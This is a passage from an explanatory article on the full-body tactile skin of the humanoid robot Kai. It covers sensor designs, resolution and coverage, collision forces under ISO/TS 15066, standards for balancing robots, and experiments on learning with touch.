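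Optical sensors use a camera to film the inside of a soft, clear pad as it deforms. They give very fine detail, but the camera needs room behind the pad and a processor has to analyse the video, so they are more practical for a fingertip than for a back.

### Touch from sixteen electrodes

All of these designs need more sensors as the area grows. Electrical impedance tomography avoids this by treating the whole skin as one conductor and locating contact from the voltages at a few electrodes. *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* (Chen, Kohlbrenner et al., 2026) describes such a skin, made largely with a 3D printer.

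Their skin has a 0.4 mm thick sheet of rubbery, conductive plastic. Patches of highly conductive fabric sit above it, attached to a soft cover. When a finger presses on the cover, the patch touches more of the sheet, so current flows more easily there. The electronics pass a small current between two of the 16 electrodes and measure the voltage, then do the same with the next pair. The 16 electrodes form 120 pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2), so a complete measurement has 120 voltages.

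The computer then has to work backwards from the voltages to the touch. It divides the sheet into small elements and uses a model of the sheet to calculate how much each voltage would change if one element became more conductive. These numbers form a matrix J, and the measured changes are approximately

ΔV = J Δσ + noise

where ΔV is the list of voltage changes and Δσ the list of conductivity changes. A fine map has many more elements than there are voltages, so countless different maps would fit the same measurement. The method picks one by preferring smooth maps:

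Δσ = (JᵀWJ + λ²R)⁻¹ JᵀW ΔV

Here W weights the measurements, R penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring elements, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The computer can calculate everything in front of ΔV in advance, so each new map takes only one matrix multiplication. It then discards the weak parts of the map and takes the weighted centre of the rest as the point of contact.

Chen and colleagues used a robot arm to press a blunt rod, 15 mm wide, against 18 places on a curved sample about the size of a forearm section. The calculated positions were off by 6 mm on average, with errors between 1.5 and 14.4 mm. That is a good result for 16 electrodes and no machine learning. But the arm pressed until the signal was stable, using different forces in different places, so the 6 mm figure does not apply to light touches.

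The flat sample, a square with sides of 15 cm, shows how much force matters. The forces in this test ran from about 1.5 to 16 newtons:

| Force level, from 1 (lightest) to 13 | Mean error in position |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 25 mm |
| 6 | 7 mm |
| 11–13 | 6 mm |

At the lightest forces, the standard deviation was 30 mm, larger than the mean error, so a single reading could be far off. Even the lowest force in the test was about fifteen times the 0.1 newtons that Kai's skin is supposed to detect. The signal reached 90% of its maximum at 12 newtons and hardly rose after that. A robot with this skin could therefore tell a light push from a firm one, but couldn't distinguish firm pushes from very hard ones.

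The skin could also separate two or three simultaneous contacts, although they appeared more blurred than a single contact did. In another trial, the team made a skin for the face of iCub, a child-sized research robot. They could not reliably print the thin conductive sheet on such a curved shape, so they doubled its thickness and fitted the electrodes by hand. Touches showed up in roughly the right places, but the team did not measure the errors.

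Kai's skin covers about 1.47 square metres, as the calculation below shows, which is 65 times the area of the flat sample. Sixty-five such sheets would need about 1,040 electrodes, compared with 18,000 sensing points, which makes them appealing for a full-size humanoid. However, the robot would get much worse readings of light touches.

### What "sensitive" can mean

A skin can be sensitive in several largely independent ways. For example, one skin may detect a feather but be unable to locate it, while another may locate every touch to the millimetre but only on the palm. The table lists five properties and the information about each in the launch reports.

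| Property | Meaning | Kai |
|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | lightest touch that gives a signal | 0.1 newtons, contact area not given |
| Spatial resolution | how finely the skin separates places | no figure, but an average spacing follows from the count |
| Coverage | share of the surface with sensors | about 80% |
| Sampling rate | readings per second from each point | no figure |
| Direction | pressure only, or sideways force too | no figure |

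#### Force threshold

Ten grams weighs about 0.1 newtons (0.010 kg × 9.8 m/s²), roughly as much as two sheets of printer paper. That is a very light touch for a robot in a shop, but human skin at its best is over a hundred times more sensitive. Most people can feel a nylon thread pressing on a fingertip with the weight of 0.07 grams.

The force threshold is hard to interpret without the contact area. A fingertip presses on about one square centimetre, which on Kai contains one or two sensing points. An open palm of 70 square centimetres presses on about 86. If each point needs 0.1 newtons to respond and the palm presses evenly, the person has to push with 8.6 newtons before the skin registers anything. Software can lower this threshold by adding up the readings of neighbouring points, but this also adds up their noise. A useful specification would therefore give the threshold for both a small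 probe and a large one.

#### Spatial resolution

The average spacing of Kai's sensing points follows from its size. Doctors estimate the surface of a human body as the square root of height in centimetres times weight in kilograms, divided by 3,600. For a person with Kai's measurements:

- surface of the body: √(173 × 70 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 1.83 m²
- surface with skin: 80% of 1.83 m² ≈ 1.47 m², or 14,700 cm²
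- density: 18,000 ÷ 14,700 ≈ 1.2 points per cm²
- spacing in a square grid: √(1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 0.9 cm, or 9 mm

Kai is not shaped exactly like a person, but this has little effect on the spacing between sensing points, which grows only with the square root of the surface area. If Kai's surface were 20% larger, the spacing would increase from 9 mm to just under 10 mm.

The assumption that the points are evenly spread is more doubtful, because designers have good reason to put more of them on the hands and forearms than on the back. If half of Kai's points were on a tenth of the covered area, the spacing would be 4 mm there and 12 mm elsewhere. None of the three reports gives the distribution.

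With a 9 mm grid, a small object touching the skin at a random place is on average 3.5 mm from the nearest sensing point. Software can often locate the contact more precisely by comparing how strongly neighbouring points respond. The grid is fine enough to distinguish a touch on the elbow from one on the forearm, but far too coarse to recognise a coin or the edge of a key.

Skins for hands are much finer. 北京日报's *当机器人“长”出皮肤，一位创业新星的北京实践* (2026), a newspaper profile of the founder of the Beijing company 途见科技, describes a stretchable skin with 400 sensors per square centimetre, spaced 0.5 mm apart. The founder says the skin can identify the pattern on a mahjong tile. Covering Kai's skin area at this density would take almost six million sensors.

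#### Coverage

At 80% coverage, Kai's skin leaves about 0.37 square metres bare, the area of six sheets of A4 paper, although Gasgoo calls it "full-body". Bare soles would make little difference to someone standing next to the robot, but bare patches around the elbows would leave out places where a moving joint can pinch.

Fine resolution and wide coverage are usually hard to combine, because both require more sensors, wires and space. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) presents the F-TAC Hand, a robot hand that achieves both on a small scale, with a resolution of 0.1 mm across 70% of its surface. Its designers had to arrange the hand around the sensors to preserve its full range of motion. According to its published figures, Kai has a much larger skin with a much coarser average resolution, and five fingertip sensors for finer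 work.

#### Sampling rate and direction

Haptica's skin takes 120 readings a second, which leaves 8 milliseconds between readings. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 8 mm in that time. At 1,000 readings a second, it would travel 1 mm. According to 光明日报's *活力中国调研行｜柔性“电子皮肤”填补机器人“感知盲区”* (2026), a gripper from a research institute in Zhejiang works at that rate and adjusts its grip between 2 newtons for fragile items and 100 newtons for heavy ones.

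The rate also limits which vibrations a sensor can record. A sensor needs more than two readings per cycle, so 120 readings a second can capture only vibrations below 60 cycles per second. When an object starts to slip, or a fingertip moves over a rough surface, many of the vibrations are faster than that. Luo and colleagues mention NUskin, a research sensor that takes 4,000 readings a second.

Slipping also involves sideways force. A glass in a robot's grip pulls down on the fingertips, and the pull grows as the glass fills, even if the fingers press no harder. A sensor that measures only pressure can't detect this change. On the body, sideways force distinguishes a person leaning on the robot's arm from one tugging at it.

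### Human skin and earlier robot skins

A young adult has roughly 230,000 nerve fibres for touch, or about 13 per square centimetre of skin. Kai has about a tenth of that density. Human touch fibres are spread very unevenly, with around 240 per square centimetre in the fingertips and around 60 in the palm. According to Robots In Life, a robotics blog, one human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, nearly as many as the sensing points on Kai's entire body.

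A common test of touch is to press two points against the skin and bring them together until the person feels only one. On the fingertip this happens at 2 to 3 mm, but on the back only at about 40 mm. By this measure, an even spacing of 9 mm would be finer than Kai needs on its back and much too coarse on its fingers. (The test makes the back look worse than it is, because people can locate a single touch there more precisely than that.)

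Human touch fibres and robot sensing points also differ in what they detect. About half of human touch fibres respond mainly to changes, such as the start of a contact or a vibration, and the rest keep responding while the pressure lasts. People also feel stretch, temperature and pain, whereas a robot's sensing point may measure only pressure. In *The science of human touch*, Maiolino writes that robots now see easily but reach their limits immediately when they have to touch something gently.

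Maiolino helped develop the skin for iCub, one of the best-known earlier robot skins. iCub, a robot from the Italian Institute of Technology, is about a metre tall and has some 4,000 capacitive sensing points. They sit on flexible triangular circuit boards with 3 cm sides. Each board has ten points, or 2.6 per square centimetre. Kai has more than four times as many points as iCub, but they are only about half as densely packed where the skin covers the body.

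In 2019, a team led by Gordon Cheng at the Technical University of Munich presented H-1, a full-size humanoid with skin on its upper body, arms, legs and the soles of its feet. The skin has 1,260 hexagonal cells, each about 2.5 cm across, that measure pressure, proximity, acceleration and temperature. The university put the total at more than 13,000 sensors, but this isn't directly comparable with Kai's 18,000 sensing points because H-1 can report touch separately at only 1,260 places.

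| Surface | Touch fibres or sensing places per cm² |
|---|---|
| 途见科技's skin for hands | 400 |
| Human fingertip | about 240 |
| Human palm | about 60 |
| Human body, average | about 13 |
| iCub, covered areas | about 2.6 |
| Kai, average | about 1.2 |
| H-1, covered areas | about 0.2 |

Kai's skin has about fourteen times as many sensing locations as H-1's if Kinetix AI counted locations, as the Chinese word 触点 ("contact points") suggests. The lead would be much smaller if the company counted separate measurements, as the Munich team did. A skin of this size continues work that began well over a decade ago, and the main new development is that a start-up has put one on a robot it wants to sell.

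### Why large skins are hard to build

#### Wiring and data

Connecting 18,000 sensors individually would take at least 18,000 wires. Wiring them in rows and columns takes far fewer, since a grid of 134 by 135 lines has more than 18,000 crossings and needs only 269 wires. But one grid can't stretch over a trunk, two arms and two legs that all move separately. Splitting the skin into 100 patches of 180 points, each a grid of 12 by 15 lines, raises the total to 2,700 wires. Designers therefore put a chip on each patch that digitizes the readings and sends them through a shared cable. This leaves only a few wires per limb, but adds a hundred chips and their connectors, any of which can fail.

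A simple grid can also register contacts that don't exist. If three fingers press on three corners of a rectangle in the grid, current can flow through those three crossings to the fourth corner's column, so the fourth corner looks pressed too. Engineers prevent this by holding all the unused lines at the same voltage, which requires more electronics.

The robot then has to process the readings. At two bytes per reading, 18,000 points produce 4.3 megabytes a second if each is read 120 times a second, and 36 megabytes if each is read 1,000 times. A modern computer can handle either, but most of the data would come from points that nothing is touching. H-1's cells transmit only when a reading changes, which cuts the processing by up to 90%, according to the Munich team.

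#### Curves and joints

A flat sheet bends easily around a forearm but can't cover a shoulder without folds or cuts, just as wrapping paper creases around a ball. One solution is to use small triangles, like iCub's. Another is to print the skin in the shape of the robot's surface, but this still takes a lot of manual work, as the trial with iCub's face shows.

Joints are harder to cover because the distance across them changes. On the outside of an elbow, 5 cm from the axis, a skin has to lengthen by almost 8 cm when the arm bends by 90 degrees. It must either survive thousands of these stretches or leave a gap. Some of the 20% of Kai's surface without sensors is probably at the joints.

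#### Drift

Soft materials keep changing shape slowly under a constant load, and their electrical properties change with temperature. 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics trade newspaper, says both problems are hard to overcome in most highly sensitive touch sensors, so samples that perform excellently in the laboratory become unreliable in a factory or an operating theatre.

A touch of 0.1 newtons raised the reading of the capacitive sensor described earlier by 4%. If the reading also rose by 0.5% for each degree of warming, a modest figure made up for illustration, a motor that warmed the skin by 8 degrees would produce the same signal as that touch. On iCub, two extra pads in each triangle respond to temperature but not to pressure, so the software can subtract the effect of warming.

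Another remedy is to let the zero point follow slow changes, so that the software treats whatever the sensor has read for the last minute or so as "no contact". This removes drift, but it also removes the signal from a person who leans on the robot for several minutes, and when the person steps away, the reading falls below zero. Designers have to choose between missing long contacts and reporting false ones.

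#### False contacts

The skin's 18,000 points are each read 120 times a second, which produces 2.16 million readings every second, so even very rare errors add up. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the software reports a contact whenever a reading exceeds four standard deviations, it will report about 68 false contacts a second. Raising the threshold to six standard deviations reduces this to about one every eight minutes. For a threshold of 0.1 newtons to meet that standard, the standard deviation of the noise at each point has to stay below 0.017 newtons.

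Requiring two successive readings above a limit of four standard deviations also reduces false contacts to about one every eight minutes, as long as the noise in the two readings is independent, but it adds a delay of 8 milliseconds. The need to limit false contacts is one reason why the lightest touch that a single sensor can detect on a laboratory bench is a poor guide to the lightest touch that a whole skin can report reliably.

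Real noise is often worse than this, because it affects many points at once. 途见科技 had this problem with a glove made of its tactile skin. Signals from different parts of the glove interfered with each other, and the computer recorded jumps when the hand was touching nothing. According to 北京日报, the team needed almost two years and several versions to solve the problem.

The robot's own movements can also cause false contact readings. Skin near a joint stretches or wrinkles as the joint bends, and the sensors can't distinguish this from an outside force. Acceleration matters less if the cover is light. A soft layer 2 mm thick weighs about 0.2 grams per square centimetre, so an arm accelerating at 20 m/s² presses it against the sensors with 0.004 newtons per square centimetre. A hard outer panel weighing 200 grams would press on the sensors under it with 4 newtons. When the arm brushes against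 the trunk, both surfaces register a real contact, but it is between two parts of the robot.

The software can deal with much of this by predicting what the skin should register in each posture and subtracting it, just as it subtracts the weight of the arm from the joint torques. This is harder for Kai because the 43 joints in its body allow so many postures. A tap on the shoulder is therefore easier to detect when the robot is standing still, as Kai was in the staff's demonstration this summer, than when it is reaching into a shelf.

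#### Wear

The skin rubs against whatever the robot touches. A palm that closes on an object once a minute, eight hours a day, does so about 175,000 times a year. Cleaning fluids, sharp edges and spilled drinks add to the damage. Luo and colleagues note that the soft materials that make a sensor sensitive often don't last under prolonged use. Chen and colleagues did not test the durability of their printed skin and list such testing as future work.

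Luo and colleagues suggest making skin from modules with replaceable layers, so that a worn patch does not require a new arm. Kai's fingers are already replaceable, but the launch and trade-show reports don't say how long the skin on the rest of its body lasts or how to replace a damaged patch. For a shop that wants to use the robot every day, the skin's lifetime and repair may matter more than whether its threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 newtons.

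## What touch adds to safety and to handling objects

Gasgoo wrote at the launch that Kai's skin detects touches of 0.1 newtons, "ensuring safe and natural close-range collaboration". Humanoid.guide adds that the same sensitivity lets the robot adjust its grip in real time. The safety and grip claims need separate tests, because a collision with a person does the most harm within a few hundredths of a second, while lifting a box takes several seconds and leaves time to correct mistakes.

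### A collision, step by step

If Kai swings an arm into someone's chest, the arm starts to press the chest inwards before the skin detects the pressure at its next reading. The controller then has to distinguish a collision from harmless contact, such as a sleeve brushing the forearm, and the motors have to brake the arm. Force can build up on the person's chest during all of these steps.

The chest behaves roughly like a spring, so the peak force is F = v√(mk), as for the elastic finger, with m now the moving mass of the arm and k the stiffness of the chest. The force peaks after a time of t = (π/2)√(m/k). The launch reports don't give the moving mass or the speed of Kai's arms, so 5 kg and 1 metre per second are assumptions. For the chest, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 uses a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. This gives:

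- energy of the arm: ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 joules
- peak force: 1 × √(5 × 25,000) ≈ 354 newtons
- time to the peak: 1.57 × √(5 ÷ 25,000) ≈ 22 milliseconds
- compression of the chest: 354 ÷ 25 ≈ 14 mm

These figures apply to a person whose back is against a wall. Someone free to move recoils, which reduces the force of the impact. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the correction from conservation of momentum. They replace m with the reduced mass, m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H), where m_R is the mass of the robot's arm and m_H is the mass of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, so the reduced mass is 4.4 kg and the peak force falls to 333 newtons.

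### How much force is acceptable

ISO/TS 15066 (2016) covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people and sets a maximum force for each region of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 140 newtons for the chest, 110 for the abdomen and 180 for the pelvis.

The limits are based partly on an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits are therefore set where pain begins, which leaves a margin before injury. But the experiment included no children, and a household robot like Kai would have to work around them.

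People tolerate a short blow better than a long squeeze. For contacts of less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force that it allows for longer ones, or 280 newtons for the chest. At 333 newtons, the example arm exceeds this limit and would have to slow to 0.84 metres per second. If the person can't move back, Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter limit of 140 newtons, which would require the arm to slow to 0.40 metres per second.

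The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, adopted these limits unchanged. It also applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, meaning a certain robot doing a certain job in a certain place, and no longer to robots themselves. Humanoid.guide's catalogue entry for Kai has "Yes" in the field "Safe with humans", but under this standard nobody can judge that without knowing what Kai is doing and how fast.

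The specification also limits pressure, because the same force does more harm on a smaller area. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. When Kai loads a dishwasher, the most dangerous surface may be the fork in its hand, which the tactile skin doesn't cover.

### Why 0.1 newtons makes little difference

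At the start of the example collision, the force rises by 25 newtons every millisecond. A skin with a detection threshold of 5 newtons would therefore detect the blow only about 0.2 milliseconds later than one with a threshold of 0.1 newtons. The interval between readings matters much more, since a skin that takes 120 readings a second can miss the first 8 milliseconds of the collision.

Braking takes time as well. Suppose the motors can brake with a force of B = 100 newtons, enough to slow a 5 kg arm by 20 m/s². If the chest has already given way by a distance x₀ when braking starts, the greatest compression x follows from the energy balance

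½mv² = ½kx² + B(x − x₀)

and the peak force is kx. For a person against a wall:

| Delay between contact and braking | Peak force |
|---|---|
| none | 267 N |
| 2 ms | 281 N |
| 5 ms | 299 N |
| 10 ms | 325 N |
| 20 ms | 353 N |
| no braking | 354 N |

The arm would have to start braking within 2 milliseconds to get below even the higher limit of 280 newtons. Braking that starts after 20 milliseconds does not reduce the first peak of force. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about robots that detect contact from their motor currents, citing experiments in which they reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. A skin detects contact sooner, but the controller and motors still take time to respond.

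Slowing down beforehand works better. Halving the speed halves the peak force in the example, to 177 newtons, without any sensor. A lighter arm also helps, but less, because force grows with the square root of the mass. An arm of 2.5 kg would produce 250 newtons. Carrying a 5 kg box that moves rigidly with the arm raises the peak to 500 newtons.

A robot that always moves slowly enough to avoid injuring someone in a collision gets little done. It can move fast while nobody is near and slow down when someone approaches, but it needs cameras or proximity sensors to detect them.

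### Padding and sensing

A touch-sensitive skin is often soft, so it can also work as padding. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of padding from that of touch sensing in 2,250 collisions. The tests used AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of airtight pads with pressure sensors inside. Pressing on a pad raises its air pressure, and the pad then signals the robot to stop. Two collaborative robot arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, hit a measuring device without the cover, with the cover but no stop signal, and with both the cover and the signal.

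When the device was free to slide back, the padding alone cut the peak force by 40% on the UR10e and 46% on the iiwa. Sensing did not measurably lower the peak further in these impacts, as the reductions with the stop signal connected were 39% and 45%.

The results changed when the device could not move away. On the UR10e, in its least restrictive safety setting, padding alone cut the peak by only 6%. The cover cut it by 10% when it triggered an ordinary protective stop and by 56% when it triggered an emergency stop. The robot reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it stopped. The large reduction occurred even though the pads needed about 2 to 8 newtons to respond, 20 to 80 times the threshold of Kai's skin.

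The benefit of padding depends on how much energy it can absorb before it is fully compressed. Svarny and colleagues estimate a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre and a compressible thickness of 16 mm at one point on their pad, which could therefore absorb about 0.38 joules there (½ × 3,000 × 0.016²). By their formula, such a pad would reduce the force in the example only modestly, from 354 to 325 newtons, because the arm carries 2.5 joules. At half the speed, the arm carries only 0.63 joules, and the pad would reduce the force from 177 to 110 newtons. Padding is therefore most useful on a robot that already moves slowly. It also has to be thick, because a 2 mm layer of the same foam could absorb only about 0.05 joules. The launch reports don't give the thickness of Kai's skin.

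The same measurements show that the formula alone is not a reliable guide. In some set-ups, the robots could move up to four times as fast as ISO/TS 15066 prescribes and still stay within the force limits. But after some collisions, the iiwa kept pressing with more than 140 newtons, even with the pad. Someone would have to measure Kai's collisions to know how it compares.

### Where a skin can protect people

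A skin is most likely to prevent harm when the contact is slow. Suppose an arm moving at 5 cm per second traps somebody against a wall. If the motors keep pushing, the force on the chest rises by 1.25 newtons per millisecond and reaches 140 newtons after 112 milliseconds. A skin with 8 milliseconds between readings, and a controller that stops the arm 50 milliseconds later, would limit the force to about 73 newtons. The robot then has to back off, because holding the arm in place would keep the person trapped. The controller uses the skin's map of the contact to determine which way to move.

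That protection doesn't require a threshold of 0.1 newtons. If Kai stopped at every touch that light, it would halt whenever a towel it was folding brushed its forearm. The controller needs a higher threshold for stopping, or a way to tell an expected touch from an unexpected one. Gasgoo reports that one module of Kai's world model rates possible movements for contact safety. This could help before the robot moves, but the robot still needs to react quickly to contact once it is moving.

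### A walking robot can't just switch off

An industrial arm can respond to a serious fault with a category 0 stop, in which the controller cuts the power and the joints brake as fast as they can. The arm stays upright because it is bolted to the floor or a table.

At its top speed of 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second), the 70 kg Kai has a kinetic energy of ½ × 70 × 1.39² ≈ 68 joules, 27 times that of the example arm. If it lost power, it would fall. Its centre of mass is about 90 cm above the floor when it stands and 15 cm when it lies down, so the fall would release about 70 × 9.8 × 0.75 ≈ 515 joules. Cutting the power during a collision would therefore cause a fall with more than seven times the collision's energy, and the robot could land on a child.

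Kai has to brake by stepping, and balance limits how hard it can brake. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a stick. If the foot is a distance d ahead of the centre of mass, which is at a height h, the robot can decelerate at up to about g × d ÷ h without tipping forward. With the foot 25 cm ahead and a height of 90 cm, that is 2.7 m/s². At that rate, stopping from full walking speed would take about half a second and 35 cm. A skin on the chest can register a person at first touch, but to avoid hitting them at that speed, the robot would have to start braking about 35 cm before contact.

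Better touch might still prevent some falls. In simulations for the TACT experiment, which the next part describes, a humanoid moving a box fell ten times without touch sensing, three times with touch and vision, and never with touch alone.

### Standards for robots that have to balance

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing a standard for this problem. ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, which the members of the responsible committee were reviewing. The work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard is due around the middle of 2028. (Novanta takes part in the working group.)

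Even then, the standard will not cover most of Kai's intended uses. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access, which leaves out homes and presumably the sales floor of a shop. For non-industrial robots, the draft refers to ISO 13482, which covers service robots and accounts for physical contact with people. A new edition of ISO 13482, meant to replace the 2014 one, was in the final approval phase in June.

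China may move faster. According to the state news agency's site 新华网, the industry ministry has opened a consultation, from 3 to 9 December 2026, on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. Another, on ethics, would require a robot to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet set any force limits that Kai could be tested against.

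### Lifting a box with the forearms

Handling objects gives a robot far more time to use its sense of touch. In *TACT*, the best-known test on a full-size humanoid, Murooka, Hoshi and colleagues (2025) put 163 hexagonal sensing cells on the chest, arms and wrists of Kaleido, a humanoid made by the Japanese company Kawasaki. Each cell measures touch and proximity. Ten times a second, the policy reads all the cells, the camera image and the joint angles, and outputs target positions for the arms. A separate controller, running 500 times a second, keeps the robot balanced.

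The robot had to pick up a box of thin folded paper between its forearms. The box fell if the robot pressed too lightly and crumpled if it pressed too hard. An operator wearing motion trackers guided the robot through the task 27 times, nine for each of three box sizes. The team then compared the full policy with one trained without touch, one trained without vision, and a replay of the operator's recorded movements. The person who judged whether a box was too badly crushed did not know which policy was running.

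| Box | Touch and vision | Vision only | Touch only | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (44 cm) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Medium (27 cm) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Small (21 cm) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Size not in training | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The robot's failures fit the sense it was missing. It tended to leave a small gap between its arm and the medium box and drop it when it lacked touch, and to crush the box when it lacked vision. But 14 attempts are very few, and if touch made no difference, a lead of ten to six or more would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The policy with touch also failed with every small box, while the replay lifted two out of three. Murooka and colleagues suspect that 27 demonstrations were too few for boxes of such different sizes.

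The robot also lifted a large plastic bag by holding it against its chest, where its head camera could see little of the bag or its own arms. Body skin seems most useful for tasks like this, and Kai's extra waist and shoulder joints suit such tasks too. However, the team did not run the bag task without touch for comparison.

### A larger test on a smaller humanoid

In *Uni-VLaT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a textile skin on the torso, shoulders, back and arms of a Unitree G1. They adapted a large pretrained policy that takes in images and written instructions, using about 50 demonstrations per task. One version had no touch input, and a second received the touch readings as an extra input. A third also had to predict, during training, what the robot would feel and see next and how its body would move. Each version attempted each task 20 times.

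| Task | No touch | Touch as input | Touch and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking after a tap on the back | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Sweeping a table | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Loading a basket | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Hugging a person | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Cleaning up in several stages | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 32% | 68% | 75% |

The average exaggerates the benefit because one task relies on a tap on the back, which a robot without touch cannot detect. Without that task, the averages are 40%, 64% and 73%, which is still a large improvement and better evidence than the paper boxes provide. Hugging is the most relevant of these tasks to the claim about safe contact, but its success rate does not measure safety, and one hug in five failed even with touch.

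### Touch in the fingers, and a weak result

Most other experiments of this kind put the sensors in a gripper or hand, so they are more relevant to Kai's five fingertip sensors than to its body skin. Their results vary widely. *PredTac* (Fan and Guo, 2026) tested a robot on plugging in a USB connector, pulling out a barbed part and turning a valve. The robot succeeded in 21% of attempts with vision only and 72% with touch.

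*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain. The benchmark has 36 everyday tasks, such as opening doors and plugging in chargers. Springs hidden inside some of the objects change how much force they need without changing how they look, which should favour a robot that can feel. The team tested two vision-only methods, and versions of them with touch added, on six of the tasks. The vision-only policies struggled to notice or react to changes in contact, but adding touch did not meaningfully help. The team suspects that the sensors covered too little of the contact and that the policies had trouble turning the readings into the right action.

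Kai's skin could help with the first problem when the contact is on the arm or trunk. It doesn't help with the second, which more sensing points may make harder. Kai has 110 times as many sensing points as Kaleido had cells, and a policy has to learn which ones matter for a task from a limited number of demonstrations. Murooka and colleagues gave their policy information about which cells were neighbours, but this slightly lowered its success rate in the simulated box task.

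*TacO* (2026) compared several types of touch sensor and concluded that simple, cheap ones can be good enough for fine work if the training is right. Every type clearly helped with inserting a plug, but many brought only a minor improvement in another task. With one simple pressure sensor, policies that used touch typically dropped a heavy object, while policies without touch typically failed to lift it all the way.

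Kai's wrist cameras may also provide some of the same information as its fingertips. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that a robot arm did better at tasks with a lot of contact when it had tactile sensors instead of a wrist camera.

### From feeling to responding

The right response to a touch depends on the situation. Pressure on Kai's chest may come from a box it should hold more firmly or from a person it should release. A tap on the back may be a request to walk or an accidental bump. The skin registers the same force in each case, so the policy has to infer the difference from the cameras, the instruction and what has just happened. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two versions with touch had identical sensors, but the one that learned to predict the consequences of contact had a success rate 15 percentage points higher in both sweeping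 and basket loading.

Policies may also learn a response that works only for the objects they trained on. *SoTa* (2026), which tested soft skins for robot hands, warns of this risk when a policy trains on a single object per task. A grip that suits one paper cup may crush a thinner one, even if the fingertips measure the pressure perfectly. For a robot meant for homes, where cups vary from kitchen to kitchen, this is a more serious limit than the sensitivity of the skin.

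Fan and Guo also trained a model to estimate touch from the camera images and the robot's own state. A policy that used these estimates instead of a sensor succeeded in 70% of attempts, almost as many as with measured touch. The model needed real touch readings for its training. A robot with a large skin could collect such readings, which would fit Kai's role as a reference body, and cheaper robots without one could then use the trained model. The estimates would not help those robots detect a person touching them from behind, where their cameras see nothing.

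## Does a human-like body help a robot learn from people?

Kinetix AI gave Kai human proportions largely so that it could learn from egocentric data, meaning video and motion recorded from the viewpoint of a person doing a task. The company's argument runs as follows:

1. People have designed rooms and tools to suit their own bodies, so a robot of similar shape can use them unchanged.
2. Recording a person costs much less than recording a robot.
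3. Converting a movement from one body to a very different one loses information.
4. A more human-like robot therefore learns more from the same recordings.

Even if the three reasons are correct, the conclusion could be wrong. The lost information might not matter much, or software might recover most of it without any change to the robot.

### Rooms and tools for human bodies

Kai has the height and arm span of an adult, so it can use existing tables, shelves and door handles, as 网易's interview points out. However, most robots at work today don't have human-like hands. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the dominant robot hand is still the gripper with two parallel fingers, which dates from the mid-1960s. Warehouses can evidently change to suit their robots. Brooks adds that suction cups have become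 common in packing, and that soft shipping packages evolved along with them.

A human-like hand can also be worse at some tasks, such as turning objects without seeing them. In simulations for *House of Dextra* (2025), a hand with three evenly spaced fingers turned objects at 1.85 radians per second, compared with 0.73 for a human-like hand. When the team built the hands, the human-like one could turn only three of 17 test objects.

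The best argument for a human-like hand is that a home robot has to do many jobs. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* that simpler mechanisms are good enough for moving an object within the hand, but that more complex hands can do a wider range of tasks. A kitchen also has to keep working for the people who live there, so it won't be rebuilt to suit a simple gripper such as a suction cup.

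This is a good reason to give a robot human size and reach, but a weaker reason to give it human joints. According to Popular Science, Boston Dynamics showed Atlas in January 2026 with wrists that bend backwards and a torso that turns 180 degrees. Such a robot can still stand at a kitchen counter. The case for copying human joints depends mostly on the recordings.

### Why companies record people

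The usual way to record a robot is teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. Every hour of data requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator and a prepared scene. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of even a low-cost station at about 20,000 dollars and estimates that all public robot recordings total roughly 20,000 hours.

For two datasets in their comparison, the difference comes from how many people collected data. For DROID, 50 people spent a year collecting 350 hours of robot data. For Egocentric-100K, 14,228 factory workers wore camera glasses and recorded 100,405 hours. Both average about seven hours per person, but giving 14,000 people camera glasses is far easier than giving them robots.

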